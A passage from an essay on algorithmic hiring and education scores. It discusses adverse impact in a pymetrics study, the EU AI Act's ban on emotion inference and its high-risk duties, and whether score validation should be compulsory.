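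An example shows how the average hides this. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for warehouse jobs, and another 1,000 from each apply for finance jobs. The software recommends 60% of group A and 40% of group B for the warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance. Overall, it recommends 50% of each group, an impact ratio of 1, but the ratio within each type of job is only 0.67. Bommasani and colleagues note that New York's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from many jobs and employers in this way.

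About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers excluded jobs with too few who did. They therefore think the true adverse impact is higher than their estimate. The results also show that efforts to remove bias do not always succeed in practice, since pymetrics had tried to remove it from each model.

The study did not test validity, because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability or later performance. The scores could have predicted performance well or badly in the jobs with adverse impact. The training label is also questionable, since it records resemblance to current employees, which is only a proxy for being good at the job. If a company has mostly hired people who take few risks, the model may learn to score cautious applicants higher whether or not caution helps them do the job.

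Of the people who applied for ten jobs, the software rejected 4% for all ten. If the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, only about 0.02% would be rejected every time. Some excess is reasonable, because a weak applicant should do badly repeatedly. But measurement error could also contribute, because pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days. If someone played badly because of a headache, the same error could affect every application they made in that period.

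### The European ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Recital 44, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, gives scientific reasons for the ban. It states that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, that even one person's expressions vary, and that the systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and generalise poorly. These criticisms closely match the findings on facial expressions by Barrett and colleagues. Another reason is the imbalance of power between employers and employees or schools and students. This reason would still apply if the technology became accurate, and the ban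 has no exception for systems with excellent validity evidence.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. They do not allow an employer to monitor general stress levels as a safety measure, so the hospital's wristband would probably be illegal in the EU. A system that detects tiredness in drivers is different because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

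The guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heart rate. The ban stops a call centre from using voices to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'. It does not cover software that reads only transcripts. This boundary has little to do with accuracy, since transcripts worked better than sound in the study of French call centres.

Other laws can apply where the ban does not. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000, for using AI to analyse the emotions of customers who called it. The bank used the results to decide whom to call back, but did not properly inform callers or give them a real chance to object. These were breaches of privacy law, and even a perfectly valid measure of frustration would not have remedied them.

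### What high-risk systems must show

Many other scores discussed in earlier sections would count as high-risk under the Act, including those employers use to choose applicants and those schools use to assess students. Emotion recognition from biometric data is also high-risk where it remains legal.

Article 10 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a measurement model. It requires developers to record their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent", and to examine the data for possible biases. A developer in pymetrics's position would have to explain what the difference between current employees and random people represents. The Act also requires risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must report that level to their customers.

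These duties could expose a bad proxy, but they do not clearly require evidence that the label represents the construct. For hiring and education systems, developers generally assess their own compliance, so the quality of the evidence will depend a lot on technical standards and on how closely regulators check those assessments.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The emotion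 ban was not postponed.

### Should validation be compulsory?

One argument against a general requirement is that it burdens employers. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation under the Uniform Guidelines for criterion-related evidence, 19 for content evidence and 25 for construct evidence. It argues that typical employers cannot understand these requirements and that the requirements discourage new hiring methods. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review agree that validation has made testing programmes costly and hard to defend.

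Small employers may also have too few employees to validate a test statistically. If a score's true correlation with performance is 0.20, a company needs about 194 employees with both scores and performance ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A company that hires ten people a year would need almost 20 years to reach that number. It might drop the test and rely on interviews, which could be less valid. The Guidelines cover interviews as well, but Local Law 144 applies only to automated tools, so the company could avoid an audit by making this switch.

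Vendors could bear much of this cost instead. A vendor with 156 clients can pool data from similar jobs, and the Guidelines already allow employers to rely on studies from elsewhere under certain conditions. Some useful tests are also cheap; Rhea and colleagues' audit needed about $3,000 in subscriptions. It is reasonable to expect the vendor to have done such a test, and an employer with ten vacancies should not have to repeat it.

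The other objection is that compulsory audits may mainly produce certificates. Dunham warns that a clean report from a vendor may give employers a false sense of security. Sarah Bana, one of the Stanford study's researchers, told Dunham that the legal risk lies with the hiring company, not the vendor. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on "null compliance" with Local Law 144, in which employers use their discretion to decide that the law does not apply to them. A validation law could fail in similar ways if vendors chose the definition, the outcome and the auditor. A vendor could, for example, validate a "teamwork" score against ratings by managers who had already seen the score.

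These are strong reasons to design the requirement carefully, but weaker reasons not to have one. Applicants cannot run a validation study, and they often do not know which software rejected them. Vendors have little reason to look for faults that customers cannot see. A rule that applies only when outcomes differ between groups does not protect applicants who are rejected because of random scores, if every group is rejected at the same rate.

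A workable rule could require every vendor to publish its definition of the construct and its stability tests. Vendors would also need evidence that a score measures the construct or predicts later performance, but only if the score affects decisions such as hiring or school admission. An independent auditor would need to set the outcome and thresholds in advance and state which claim was tested when publishing the result. For the random leadership score, the auditor could accurately report "similar selection rates across groups", but "passed an independent audit" would encourage employers to believe that the score measures leadership.
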